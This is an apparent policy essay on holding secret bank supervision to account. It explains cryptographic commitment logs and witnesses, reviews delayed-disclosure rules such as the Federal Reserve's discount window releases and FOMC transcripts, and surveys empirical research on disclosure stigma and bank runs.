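A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, but even a tiny change to the file gives an unrelated one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so an agency that publishes the hash of a letter today can't pass off a different letter as the original next year.

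A bare hash hides a long, unpredictable document well enough, but a short entry can be found by guessing. Suppose the OCC logged each new rating in a fixed form (bank, rating and date) and published the hash. With 986 institutions, five ratings and 365 days, there are about 1.8 million possible entries in a year. A laptop can hash them all in seconds and find the match. The software engineer Filippo Valsorda met the same problem with email addresses when he built a public directory of encryption keys. He explains in *Building a Transparent Keyserver* that an attacker can guess addresses offline and test each guess against the published hashes.

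The remedy is to add a random value that nobody can guess:

c = H(record, random value)

Here H is the hash function and c is a commitment. With a 256-bit random value, someone testing a guess about the record would have to try about 10^77 values with that guess. The agency later "opens" the commitment by releasing the record and the random value, and anyone can then recompute c. Each entry needs its own random value, because otherwise opening one entry would expose all the others to guessing.

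### From four entries to a million

An agency could still drop an awkward commitment from a loose list. A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, ties the list together by hashing the entries in pairs. For four commitments, c1 to c4, the steps are:

- h1 = H(c1), h2 = H(c2), h3 = H(c3), h4 = H(c4)
- h12 = H(h1, h2) and h34 = H(h3, h4)
- root = H(h12, h34)

The agency publishes the root. To prove that c3 is in the log, it supplies h4 and h12. The checker hashes c3 to get h3, combines that with h4 to get h34, and combines h12 with h34. If the result equals the published root, c3 is in the log.

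Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 entries (2 to the power of 20) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, whereas the full list of hashes would take more than 33 million bytes. The agency can also give a short proof that it has only added to the log. If a four-entry log gains four more entries, the new root is made by hashing the old root together with a single hash covering entries five to eight, so supplying that one hash shows that the first four have not changed. Other sizes can take a few more hashes.

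### Why somebody else must remember the root

None of this helps if only the agency has a record of the old root, because it could alter an entry, rebuild the tree and present the new root as the original.

Certificate Transparency, which protects the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, solves this problem by letting outsiders keep copies of the log. A browser trusts a website because a company called a certificate authority has vouched for it. In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Engineers responded with public logs built on Merkle trees. Many browsers now reject a certificate without proof that at least two logs have accepted it, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). That proof is a signed timestamp, and anyone who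 holds one can later request proof that the log contains the certificate. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft from the IETF, which writes internet standards, treats a log's failure to provide this as evidence against it.

Someone also has to check the log, as Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, learned. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority, Fina, issued twelve certificates for one of Cloudflare's numerical addresses without permission, apparently while testing its systems. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare did not act until September 2025, after outsiders had noticed them. Cloudflare sells a service that alerts customers to unauthorized certificates, but the service did not cover numerical addresses, and it produced so many routine alerts that the company had not switched it on for all its own domains. Cloudflare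 found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates. Its *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* describes a later fix that filters out the routine alerts.

Copies alone do not stop an agency from showing one version of its log to Congress and another to a court. Newer systems add witnesses, independent bodies that sign each new root only after checking that the new log extends the one they signed before. A single honest witness can catch a rewrite, according to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, but detecting two parallel histories takes several. If a root counts only when three of five witnesses have signed it, two conflicting roots need six signatures, so at least one witness must have signed both. The IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026) notes that such a fork is permanent and easy to detect, so the agency would also have to keep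 Congress and the court from ever comparing their versions.

Witnesses see only hashes, so a university or a bankers' association could serve as one without access to anything confidential. The witnesses need to be independent of one another, however. Transparency.dev reports 15 witness devices with custodians around the world, but acknowledges that a single team at Google is responsible for the network.

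### A design for sealed surveillance orders

Certificates are public anyway, but *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) offers the closest design for records that must stay secret. US investigators can ask a judge to order a technology company to hand over a user's data. The judge often seals the order so that the suspect does not find out, and often forbids the company to mention it. Courts then forget to lift many of the seals, so orders that were meant to be secret for a limited time stay secret permanently.

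Frankle and colleagues assume that judges follow the rules but may be forgetful, and that investigators and companies may cheat. They mention a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who allegedly forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Each party posts something to a public ledger that nobody can edit:

| Party | What it posts |
| --- | --- |
| Judge | A commitment to each order and the date the seal expires; optionally, details such as the suspected crime |
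| Law enforcement agency | A commitment to its request to the company, and a proof that the request matches a judge's order |
| Company | A commitment to the data it handed over, and a proof that the order covered the data |
| An analyst, such as the courts' administrative office | Statistics that the courts compute jointly |

The proofs are "zero-knowledge", meaning they show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else. An agency can show that the email address in its request is the one a judge approved, without disclosing the address. If linking the request to a particular order would reveal too much, the agency can show only that it matches one of 1,000 recent orders. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park had earlier proposed similar proofs for courts that apply secret law.

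The statistics use multiparty computation, which lets courts add up their figures without showing them to one another. Suppose one judge has issued 7 orders and another 5. The first judge splits her 7 into 41, −60 and 26, and sends one number to each of three appeals courts. The second splits his 5 into −13, 30 and −12 and does the same. Each appeals court adds the two numbers it received and publishes the sum. The three sums are 28, −30 and 14, which total 12. No appeals court learns either judge's figure. The real design uses twelve appeals courts and draws the numbers so that even eleven courts working together would learn nothing.

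The system needed modest computing resources, even on 2018 hardware. Computing a sum across 1,000 judges took under 20 seconds, though answering more complex questions, such as how many courts had issued more than ten orders to Google, took tens of minutes for a few hundred judges. Each proof was 287 bytes and took from a few seconds to a couple of minutes to generate and at most about a third of a second to check. The tests used random data and one computer simulating all the courts, so it is unknown how smoothly real courthouses would run the system.

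Panwar, Vishwanathan and colleagues, in *SAMPL* (2019), object that the design relies on honest logging. Agencies forget to log requests, and a company that sees an agency cheat may keep quiet for fear of retribution. A bank might do the same. They add an "enforcer", who checks every request and reply against the judge's order before passing it on, and suggest that inspectors general fill the role. In their tests, checking 50 days of email for 30 people took roughly ten seconds of computation. But an inspector general who clears each request in advance would later be auditing her own decisions. Panwar and colleagues also have to assume that the agency and the company do not bypass her.

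In both designs, a judge commits to an order before the investigators act on it, so their request can be checked against the judge's independent commitment. Bank supervision lacks this important check. The OCC both decides on a request and makes it. The regional director's approval under the FDIC's 2015 policy could serve the same purpose as the judge's order, though the director works for the agency making the request.

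Much of the cryptography may be unnecessary here. *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* (2022) contrasts zero-knowledge systems with a simpler one that lets auditors read the log, which gives weaker confidentiality. An inspector general may already read supervisory letters, so she doesn't need zero-knowledge proofs, though she still needs commitments and witnesses to be sure that the letters haven't changed. The proofs would help only to reassure a public that can't read the letters yet. They could show, for instance, that every entry cites a permitted legal ground, but not that the ground the examiner entered was the real one.

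### One letter over two years

Suppose the OCC signs a letter on 1 March 2027 telling a bank to reduce its holdings of long-term bonds, and the rules require release after two years. The letter has twelve paragraphs, one of which names a private borrower. The OCC's software commits to each paragraph separately, with its own random value, and joins the twelve commitments in a tree whose root, c, represents the whole letter. If the software hashed the letter as one file, blacking out the borrower's name before release would change the hash, and nobody could check the rest of the letter against the original hash.

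The bank receives the letter and the twelve random values and recomputes c, so the OCC can't commit to a gentler letter than the one it sent. The inspector general gets a copy too. That evening the OCC adds c to the public log with the release date but without the bank's name. It posts entries in one daily batch for the whole agency, because an entry from a small regional office just after bad news about a local bank would strongly suggest which bank received the letter. The witnesses check the new root and sign it.

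In 2028 the bank fails, and Congress asks whether the OCC had warned it firmly enough. If an official edits the letter, it no longer matches c, and changing c would produce a root that the witnesses never signed. If he deletes the letter, the log still shows an entry due for release in March 2029. He also cannot add a sterner letter backdated to 2027, because it would have to appear under a root from that year.

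On 1 March 2029 the OCC publishes eleven paragraphs with their random values, only the commitment to the twelfth, and the hashes that connect c to a signed root. With about a million entries in the log, those hashes are the 640-byte proof described above. Any reader can confirm that the eleven paragraphs are unchanged since 2027 and that the OCC has withheld one.

All of this depends on the random values surviving for two years. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void its own election because the count needed keys from all three trustees and one had lost his, according to Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association will now require only two of the three keys, according to NDTV's *World's Top Crypto Experts Lose Key To Their Own Election*. The OCC could likewise encrypt a backup and divide the key among itself, its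 inspector general and a court, so that any two could recover the letter. To prevent secret early access, the holders could adopt the "transparent decryption" described in *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023), using their shares only after a request for access appears in a public log.

### Missing calls, false entries and lost keys

No commitment exists for a call that nobody logged, and Frankle and colleagues concede that technology can't ensure that a ledger matches events. For cases where an agency and a company collude, Frankle and colleagues rely on the trial judge to ask for the records when the data appears as evidence, but bank supervision rarely reaches a trial. Certificate Transparency avoids this problem because browsers refuse unlogged certificates. A statute could copy this by letting banks ignore any request that arrives without proof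 of logging. That would probably work for letters, but less well for a hint over the telephone, which a nervous bank might follow anyway. An auditor could still use phone records to find some unlogged calls, but not remarks made in person.

A commitment also preserves an entry that was false when it was written. It helps if the examiner and the bank each commit to their own account before seeing the other's, because neither can then change its account to match. An auditor can then ask about any differences, but this won't expose a false story that the two agreed on beforehand.

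Even simple comparisons of two sides' records can be worthwhile. *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (2024) compared official counts of these secret FBI demands for customer records with the counts companies publish. The two appeared consistent, but the researchers found other discrepancies in the data, which outsiders had apparently not been checking closely. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence corrected the discrepancies after the researchers reported them.

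Lost keys are harder to judge because, as Valsorda warns, losing an original record looks exactly like refusing to produce it. Cloudflare had the opposite problem with Fina, which said it had destroyed the keys to its unauthorised certificates. Cloudflare had no way to verify that claim. An auditor can examine backups and access records, and look for a pattern in the losses over time. Suppose 50 of 1,000 letters later prove embarrassing and the agency loses the random values for ten letters. If the losses were random, the chance that six or more of the ten would be embarrassing is about two in a million. A single loss may never be explained, so the rules should require the inspector general to release her own copy whenever the agency can't open an entry, whatever the reason.

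## Publishing supervisory actions after a delay

The imagined OCC letter about long-term bonds had a release date two years after signing. No American law sets such a date for real supervisory letters. Central banks use lagged disclosure for several other kinds of record, publishing them after a fixed period or a defined event. Small differences in how the disclosure rules are worded determine how much the public learns and when.

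### Choices in drafting a rule

The effect of a publication delay depends on when the clock starts. Suppose the OCC signs a letter in March 2027 and closes the matter three years later. With a two-year delay, the letter becomes public in March 2029 if the clock starts at signing, and in March 2032 if it starts at closure. Starting at closure protects a bank that is still fixing the problem, but it also rewards an agency for leaving matters open indefinitely. Most of this problem could be solved by requiring release two years after closure or four years after signing, whichever came first. The letter would then come out by March 2031 at the latest.

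Names are more sensitive than totals, so the usual compromise is to publish totals early and names late. An agency could safely publish a quarterly count of the times its examiners asked banks to reconsider a customer. A sudden jump would suggest a campaign, but the figure would not help any one customer prove anything. Even totals can reveal a bank's identity when few banks fit the description.

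The rule must also specify who may change the release date, and whether release is automatic or only on request. Automatic release is much better for outsiders, because people rarely request a letter they don't know exists.

### Bloomberg's request and the two-year rule

The Federal Reserve's practice of naming borrowers grew out of a lawsuit. Banks that need cash can borrow from its "discount window", and in 2008 many also used emergency programmes. Bloomberg News requested details of the April and May 2008 loans under FOIA (Jacobs, 2010, *Bloomberg, L.P. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System*). The Board withheld the borrowers' names, the amounts and the dates. It relied on Exemption 4, which protects confidential commercial information "obtained from a person" (Katyal, West and colleagues, 2010, *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition*).

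Dennis Jacobs, chief judge of the federal appeals court in New York, ruled in March 2010 that the exemption did not apply because the Federal Reserve had made the loans itself and had not obtained these facts from anyone. The Board and the Clearing House, an association of large banks, also argued that publication would expose the borrowers' earlier distress and make troubled banks hesitate to seek help, according to JURIST's *Second Circuit orders Federal Reserve to release lending data to media* (2010). The court thought this plausible but left it to Congress to weigh.

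The Clearing House asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and the government opposed the request. After the Court declined, the Federal Reserve contacted each affected institution and then released the records on 31 March 2011, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Disclosing Borrowing Information*. Bloomberg had waited almost three years for them. Its victory would not make supervisory letters public, because Exemption 8 covers those letters even when the agency wrote them.

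The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2014) describes critics' anger that the Federal Reserve had extended more than $1 trillion in assistance without any input from Congress. Meanwhile, the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 had added a disclosure rule to the U.S. Code's *Enumerated powers* of the Federal Reserve Board. For each discount window loan, the Board must publish the borrower's name, the amount, the interest rate and the collateral on the last day of the eighth quarter after the quarter of the loan. A bank that borrowed on 3 January 2023 therefore stayed anonymous for almost 27 months, and one that borrowed on 31 March for 24. Both appeared in the same 2025 release, among the 3,525 transactions that the ABA Banking Journal counted for the first quarter of 2023.

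Emergency programmes follow a different schedule, with publication due one year after the Board ends the programme. To prevent the Board from delaying publication by leaving an idle programme formally open, Congress provided that a programme counts as ended no later than 24 months after it stops lending. Publication is therefore due within three years of the end of lending. The statute gives nobody the power to extend the deadline, but the Federal Reserve's chair may publish early if doing so serves the public interest and would not harm the lending.

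In exchange, Congress exempted the information from FOIA until the release date, so a reporter who repeated Bloomberg's request today would fail. The public still seems better off under this arrangement. The Board must also publish each Reserve Bank's condition weekly, so the public can see the volume of lending almost immediately and the borrowers' names two years later, without anyone having to sue.

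### Transcripts, diaries and enforcement orders

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, publishes transcripts of its meetings after five years. It releases a whole calendar year at a time, so the transcript of a January meeting is almost six years old when it appears. The committee set this policy itself and could change it.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets rates for the euro area and supervises its largest banks, publishes its executive board members' diaries after about three months. It began doing so after criticism of their private contacts with investors. In May 2015 one member, Benoît Cœuré, had told a closed London event attended by hedge fund managers that the ECB would temporarily speed up its bond purchases. The public got the text the next morning. The diaries list who met whom and roughly why, as the White House's log of regulatory meetings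 does, but they omit what anyone asked for. The Federal Reserve posts its chair's calendar in its *FOIA Reading Rooms*. Neither the diaries nor the calendar would show an examiner's telephone call to a bank.

Formal enforcement orders come out much sooner. Under a 1989 law, the OCC treats all its formal actions since 8 August 1989 as public, except for some agreements. The statute, 12 U.S.C. 1818(u), lets an agency delay publishing a final order for a reasonable time, but only if it finds in writing that publication would seriously threaten a bank's safety.

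| Record | Usual delay | What starts the clock | Who can postpone release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal enforcement orders | Weeks | The final order | The agency, with a written finding |
| ECB board diaries | About three months | The meeting | The ECB |
| Discount window loans | 24 to 27 months | The end of the quarter of the loan | Only Congress |
| Emergency lending programmes | One year | The end of the programme | Only Congress |
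| Rate-setting transcripts | Five to six years | The end of the calendar year | The committee |

The two lending rules are the best model for supervisory letters, because the agency with something to hide cannot change the date.

### Release after a failure

Seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve published many of its supervisory letters to the bank alongside Michael Barr's review. The usual argument for secrecy, that disclosure could cause a run, mostly no longer applied because the bank had already failed. The release gave outsiders rare evidence of leniency, including that supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding they never delivered.

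The Federal Reserve chose to publish, selected the documents and wrote the accompanying review of its own work. No rule required it to do any of this, and the OCC could likewise lawfully refuse to publish after a national bank fails. The OCC proposes to state expressly that an examination report stays confidential whether or not the bank is still operating.

Congress could require publication automatically whenever a bank fails, but readers would then see only the warnings to banks that failed. An outsider can't tell how damning thirty-one open findings are without knowing how many the surviving banks had, and in this case only the Federal Reserve could supply that number. Nothing would be published about a bank that survived lax supervision through luck. The rule would also usually miss a bank whose supervisor had pressed it to drop a lawful customer, since losing a few customers rarely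 causes a bank to fail.

### Delay and the presidential term

Publishing supervisory actions after a fixed delay would cover surviving banks as well, but voters may get the information too late to use it. Suppose an agency takes supervisory actions at an even rate throughout a four-year presidential term. If it publishes each action after *d* years, where *d* is no more than four, the share that becomes public before the term ends is (4 − *d*) / 4. Voters see slightly less than that because the election comes about ten and a half weeks before the end of the term.

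| Delay | Public before the term ends | Public before the election |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three months | 94% | 89% |
| One year | 75% | 70% |
| Two years | 50% | 45% |
| Five years | None | None |

Officials who know the rule can time their requests so that fewer become public before the term ends than these averages suggest. If they save two-thirds of their most questionable requests for the second half of the term, a two-year delay exposes only a third of those requests before the term ends. A one-year delay is harder to exploit this way, because only requests made in the final year stay unpublished until the term is over.

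The delay also uses up the time an injured customer has to sue. A suit for damages against a state official for violating the Constitution is generally subject to the state's time limit for personal-injury claims, which is three years in New York and two in California. A person with a claim against the federal government for an employee's wrongful act normally has two years to present it, and a challenge to a federal agency's action must usually be filed within six. The period often starts when the plaintiff learns of the injury. If a bank closed a customer's account, a court could well start the period on the day she got the closing letter, even though she didn't yet know that a supervisor was involved.

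If records were published after two years, the New York plaintiff would have about a year left to sue and the California plaintiff would have no time left. If they were published after five years, only the challenge to the federal agency would still be possible, and the general five-year limit for federal crimes would be expiring. Courts sometimes extend these periods when a defendant has concealed the facts, but the plaintiff must first persuade the court to do so. Congress could fix this by starting the limitations period at publication for any claim that depends on a delayed record.

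### Reforms since 2020

In January 2020, Randal Quarles, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued for more openness in *Spontaneity and order*, a speech to a meeting of banking lawyers (Quarles 2020). According to the Federalist Society's *Quarles Conundrum of Bank Supervision*, he asked how to reconcile the public interest in supervision that is confidential, quick and tailored to each bank with the public interest in government that is fair, predictable and accountable.

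Quarles's answers mostly concerned the supervisors' standards. He wanted to limit matters requiring attention to breaches of law and material threats to a bank's soundness, use non-binding recommendations for lesser concerns, and routinely subject important supervisory communications to independent review, according to Reg Report's *Quarles outlines multi-faceted approach for addressing 'transparency, clarity' in bank supervision* (2020). Later that year the Federal Reserve made it easier for banks to share confidential supervisory information with affiliates, outside lawyers and auditors. The OCC and FDIC's 2026 rule on matters requiring attention resembles his first suggestion. These changes help banks' lawyers, but they don't let a customer whom a bank has dropped read the supervisory letter.

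Most of what the agencies did in 2025 and 2026 fits the same pattern, describing how supervisors should behave. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve published the operating principles it had given its supervisors, which tell them to focus on material financial risks. The OCC published revised manuals in 2026 and proposed a further rule on matters requiring attention for violations of law, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*.

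The public could see individual letters only under the proposals to loosen the secrecy rules, and then only after 25 years. Under the OCC's version, someone would have to file a FOIA request for a record at least that old, and the agency could still refuse if an exemption applied and it found "good cause". The FDIC's *Disclosure of Information* (2026) would let a bank disclose information of that age unless the FDIC told it not to. Publication would then depend on the bank still existing and choosing to publish, and the United States has fewer than half as many insured banks as it had 25 years ago.

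| Measure | Status | What the public can read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Reserve's supervisory principles | In use since 2025 | The principles |
| OCC and FDIC rule on matters requiring attention | Final; in force since November 2026 | The standard for issuing them |
| OCC's revised manuals | In use since 2026 | Examiners' procedures |
| OCC's disclosure rule | Proposed; comments closed 5 October 2026 | Letters at least 25 years old, on request and with exceptions |
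| FDIC's disclosure rule | Proposed; comments closed 5 October 2026 | Letters at least 25 years old, if the bank publishes them and the FDIC does not object |

Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) says the Federal Reserve might follow with a similar proposal.

The OCC defends the 25-year delay by arguing that by then most of the people involved have left, the criticisms no longer apply, and competitors learn nothing about the bank's current condition. This is a good argument for releasing old letters but a weak one for waiting 25 years, because much of it would hold after ten. An examiner's request that a bank drop a customer may reveal nothing about the bank's condition even on the day the examiner makes it. Under either the OCC's or the FDIC's proposal, the FDIC's 2022 crypto pause letters, which became public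 through a lawsuit, would not have been published until 2047. Both agencies ask for comments on whether another period would be better.

The OCC's proposed exception for non-profit bodies, including universities and think tanks, might make aggregated data available sooner. Each collection of data would need a written agreement and could last no more than three months. These bodies could use the data to see, for instance, whether examiners were closing old criticisms faster than before. The results would depend on which banks chose to take part, and a bank that had benefited from leniency would have little reason to. The FDIC is still asking whether to allow anything similar, and how to keep readers from identifying individual banks.

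### Ways round a delay

Extensions can keep records secret long after their release date. A 1992 law required the government to publish its records on the assassination of President Kennedy in full by October 2017, but it let the president postpone release to prevent certain harms. Donald Trump and Joe Biden both postponed it, and thousands of documents stayed partly secret until 2025. For supervisory letters, a single two-year extension would turn a two-year delay into four years, so no extended letter would come out during the presidential term in which the agency sent it. Agencies would probably extend the most embarrassing letters first. An extension should therefore require the consent of someone outside the agency, and lapse unless that person renews it.

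The power to publish early needs limits too. The OCC's proposal would let it release non-public information whenever it decides that doing so "may be necessary or appropriate". The FDIC's would let its chairman or senior staff do so for "good cause", after weighing factors such as the purpose of the disclosure and the risk to financial stability. A new agency head could use either power to publish a predecessor's worst letters while keeping current ones secret. If an agency releases one letter of a certain kind early, it should have to release all its letters of that kind from the same period, including any sent under its current leadership.

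Even a letter published on time may tell readers little. The OCC gives the example of a 30-year-old record in which it might black out personal details, and few people would object to that. But if the FDIC blacked out the names of three payday lenders whose accounts an examiner had asked a bank to reconsider, it would protect the lenders' privacy but also keep them from learning that the letter concerned them. The agency could privately send each lender its own part of the letter, much as the Reserve Banks contacted borrowers before the 2011 release. A summary can hide as much as a redaction. "Discussed management of customer risk" would accurately describe that examiner's call, so the rule should require the exact words of the request.

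An agency can sometimes avoid publishing an action by relabeling it. In 2017 the OCC described operating agreements and certain written conditions as "informal" enforcement actions. Covington's *OCC Bulletin 2017-48 Updated Guidance on Bank Enforcement Actions* (2017) pointed out that the statute often requires their publication. The new label did not change the law, but if a rule uses the agency's own categories to define what must be published, the agency can keep a letter secret by renaming it. A safer rule would define the category by content, such as any request that a bank change its conduct.

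Finally, officials can avoid publication by not writing things down. The Federal Open Market Committee once kept a detailed account of its meetings and published it after about five years. In 1975 David Merrill, a law student, sued for faster access to the committee's records. The committee stopped producing the account in 1976, partly because it feared that a court or Congress would force it to release the account early. Staff continued to tape the meetings to help them write shorter minutes, and kept typed transcripts that many members apparently did not know about until Congress pressed the Federal Reserve on the subject in 1993. The current rule of publishing transcripts after five years dates from that discovery.

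Bank examiners have no such tapes. If they began making requests by telephone instead of by letter, less would be published each year under a release rule that covered only letters. The rule would therefore have to cover contact logs as well.

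## What disclosure does to banks and to supervisors

Opponents of publishing supervisory records predict that it will cause bank runs and that officials will stop speaking frankly. Supporters expect officials to behave better. Economists have tested these predictions mainly on records other than supervisory letters, such as lists of emergency loans, formal enforcement orders and transcripts of interest-rate meetings.

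### Naming banks in a panic

In February 1932 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a new federal agency, began lending to banks confidentially. On 22 August the Clerk of the House of Representatives, acting on his own initiative, started publishing partial lists of the borrowers. Anbil (2018), in *Managing stigma during a financial crisis*, found that depositors withdrew more from banks on the lists than from banks left off them. She concluded that borrowing would carry less stigma if the lender never named its borrowers.

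Her comparison assumes that the listed banks were otherwise no weaker than the rest. If they were weaker, some depositors would have withdrawn their money even without the lists. The setting was also close to the worst case for disclosure, because deposits had no federal insurance, the country was in the middle of a banking collapse, and the oldest loans were less than seven months old. Even then, Anbil reported in a 2017 version of *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis*, the stigma faded for banks on the early lists once later lists named others.

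A supervisor's public verdict on a bank may affect it for longer. In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every US bank, and regulators reopened them in stages, so the public could treat an early reopening as a sign of health. Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer (2023), in *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions*, found that the stigma of reopening late lasted a decade. Money moved from the late banks to the early ones, but this had no measurable effect on how fast local economies recovered. The late banks were presumably weaker already, so some of the apparent stigma may have been reasonable caution.

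### Publishing enforcement orders

The closest evidence on supervisory criticism comes from the 1989 law that made formal orders public. More than 100 insured banks a year were failing at the time. At first, a bank could stay out of the public record by negotiating a "written agreement" instead of a cease-and-desist order, but Congress closed that loophole in November 1990.

Jordan, Peek and Rosengren (1999), in *The Impact of Greater Bank Disclosure Amidst a Banking Crisis*, studied 35 publicly traded bank holding companies that announced formal actions between 1989 and 1994. Over the three days around the announcement, the companies' shares fell about 5% further than their usual relationship to the market would predict. After a month they had lagged the market by about 8%. Deposits moved much less in the same quarter, except for large fixed-term deposits, which insurance often did not fully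 cover.

| Type of deposit | Average change in the quarter of the announcement |
| --- | --- |
| Transaction accounts | +1.8% |
| Savings | −2.6% |
| Small fixed-term deposits | +0.4% |
| Large fixed-term deposits | −10.3% |
| All deposits | −1.7% |

Investors also seem to have read the announcements with some care instead of selling indiscriminately in a panic. Shares fell 8.4% at the four companies that had not reported a quarterly loss in the previous year, but only 1.4% at the nine that had reported three, because the market already knew most of the bad news. When Bank of Boston became the first in New England to announce an action, the shares of its regional rivals fell 2.6% on average. Shares fell 6.1% at the one-third of those rivals with the most commercial property lending and hardly moved at the one-third with the least.

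This is good evidence that publishing a serious criticism need not start a run, but it has gaps. The deposit figures have no comparison group, so we can't tell how much depositors would have withdrawn anyway. Jordan and colleagues also dropped four companies whose shares had already fallen below $2, and those may have been the most likely to suffer a run.

Depositors can also leave much faster now. Washington Mutual lost $19 billion, or 10% of its deposits, over 16 days in 2008, while Silicon Valley Bank lost $42 billion, a quarter of its deposits, in a single day in 2023, according to *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar, 2024). A result from the early 1990s therefore gives little reassurance about a bank whose customers are mostly uninsured and can move their money by phone.

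Kleymenova and Tomy, in *Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility*, found that deposits leaving a bank under a public order went mainly to other banks in the same and surrounding counties, and came back in the years after the order ended. Depositors were apparently reacting to an unresolved problem, which suggests that publishing a criticism only after the supervisor has closed it would avoid most of the withdrawals.

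### What banks pay to avoid the discount window

Banks act as though exposure would harm them. In December 2007 the Federal Reserve began auctioning loans to banks that were reluctant to borrow from its discount window. Both kinds of loan had the same collateral and eligibility requirements, so a bank that bid more than the window's rate was paying to avoid the window. *Discount window stigma during the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues, 2015) estimates this premium at about 44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), rising to 126 after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. On a 28-day loan of $1 billion, that is about $340,000 before the bankruptcy and $980,000 after.

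No rule required the Federal Reserve to name borrowers in 2007 and 2008, but banks still feared that someone would guess they had borrowed, or that their supervisors would think less of them for it. Their reluctance to borrow is often cited as evidence against naming borrowers, even though the names were secret at the time.

The premium may reflect banks' wish to signal strength rather than fear. Auction bidders learned only three days later whether they had won, so a bank that could wait showed that it did not need cash that night. Gauthier, Lehar and colleagues argue that sound banks paid extra to send this signal. They found that banks that had used the auctions in 2008 paid about 31 basis points less for interbank loans in 2010 than banks that had used the window. But stronger banks may have been more likely to choose the auctions, and they would have borrowed more cheaply in any case.

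*Adverse Selection in Central Bank Lending* (Beyhaghi and Gerlach, 2023) examined all 42,726 loans made under the discount window's main programme from 2003 to 2019 and found no general fall in borrowers' share prices. During the financial crisis, their share prices rose by about 1% over three days.

They also tested whether supervisors punished banks for borrowing. Many state-chartered banks alternate between Federal Reserve examiners, whose institution holds the loan records, and state examiners, who normally can't see them. Federal Reserve examiners did not downgrade borrowers more often when their turn came, as would be expected if the Federal Reserve held borrowing against a bank. Fewer than 1% of the Richmond Fed's examination reports on banks that had borrowed mentioned the borrowing.

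Beyhaghi and Gerlach suggest that secrecy sustains the stigma, since banks can't see that earlier borrowers came to no harm. But they also found that borrowers later defaulted about three times as often as non-borrowers, after allowing for what the public could observe, so borrowing was a sign of risk that the market did not have. The lack of a penalty while the loans were secret is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if the Federal Reserve had named borrowers the next morning.

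Laboratory experiments point to another remedy. In *Overcoming Discount Window Stigma*, Armantier and Holt (2020) had participants play a game in which borrowing could signal weakness. Having players borrow regularly at random reduced the stigma, because a loan then revealed less about whether the borrower needed it. Making borrowing cheaper or harder to detect did not help. A further experiment found that stigma was hard to remove once it had formed. The participants were not bank treasurers and played for modest sums, but the same reasoning applies to supervisory letters. A published letter would do less harm if readers knew that nearly every bank received such letters.

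### Loans named two years later

The Federal Reserve's release of discount window records in March 2011, after Bloomberg's lawsuit, is a direct test of lagged disclosure, because most of the loans were between one and three years old. An early draft of *Consequences of Mandated Bank Liquidity Disclosures* (Kleymenova, 2013) compared 197 publicly traded borrowers with similar banks that had not borrowed. Investors apparently took the news well, as the borrowers' shares gained about 1.1% relative to the others over four days. The borrowers also paid about 1.16 percentage points less on new bonds.

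One reason may be that the weakest banks had already dropped out of the sample. Kleymenova began with 473 borrowers and lost more than half, partly because the sample included only banks that had survived and had public accounts. A bank in the sample that was named in 2011 for a 2008 loan had therefore survived the crisis. Delay protects banks partly because those that publicity might have destroyed have either recovered or failed by the release date.

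After the release, the borrowers nonetheless held more cash and other liquid assets and made fewer risky loans, which Kleymenova reads as an attempt to avoid needing the window again. If she is right, even a delayed and well-received disclosure made banks reluctant to use a facility meant to stop panics. But new rules after the crisis were also pushing banks to make these changes, and may have had more effect on those that had run short of cash.

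Blau, Hein and Whitby (2016) found no share-price reaction when the Federal Reserve published details of its emergency lending. Banks' share prices had fallen almost immediately after they borrowed, and fell furthest at banks with the largest loans, even though the borrowers' names were secret at the time. The researchers infer that investors had found out who was borrowing. But whatever drove a bank to borrow may also have driven down its shares. The fall is also hard to reconcile with Beyhaghi and Gerlach's finding that prices rose after borrowing in the crisis, though the two studies cover different sets of loans.

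An average reaction of zero can also hide gains at some banks and losses at others. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner raise this problem in their work on the Federal Reserve's stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a severe recession. Using measures that account for this problem, they found that publishing the results gave investors new information about the tested banks and the industry.

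Since 2010, banks have known that the Federal Reserve will name discount window borrowers after about two years, and many still avoid the window. Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar examined overnight loans in the federal funds market between 2014 and 2024, and treated any bank that paid more than the window's rate as avoiding it. Over the decade, such banks would have saved 10.1% of their interest costs by using the window instead, compared with 7.5% during the financial crisis. Many faced no practical obstacle to borrowing there. Banks that overpaid in March 2023 had already pledged enough collateral to borrow about three-quarters of the money from the window that day.

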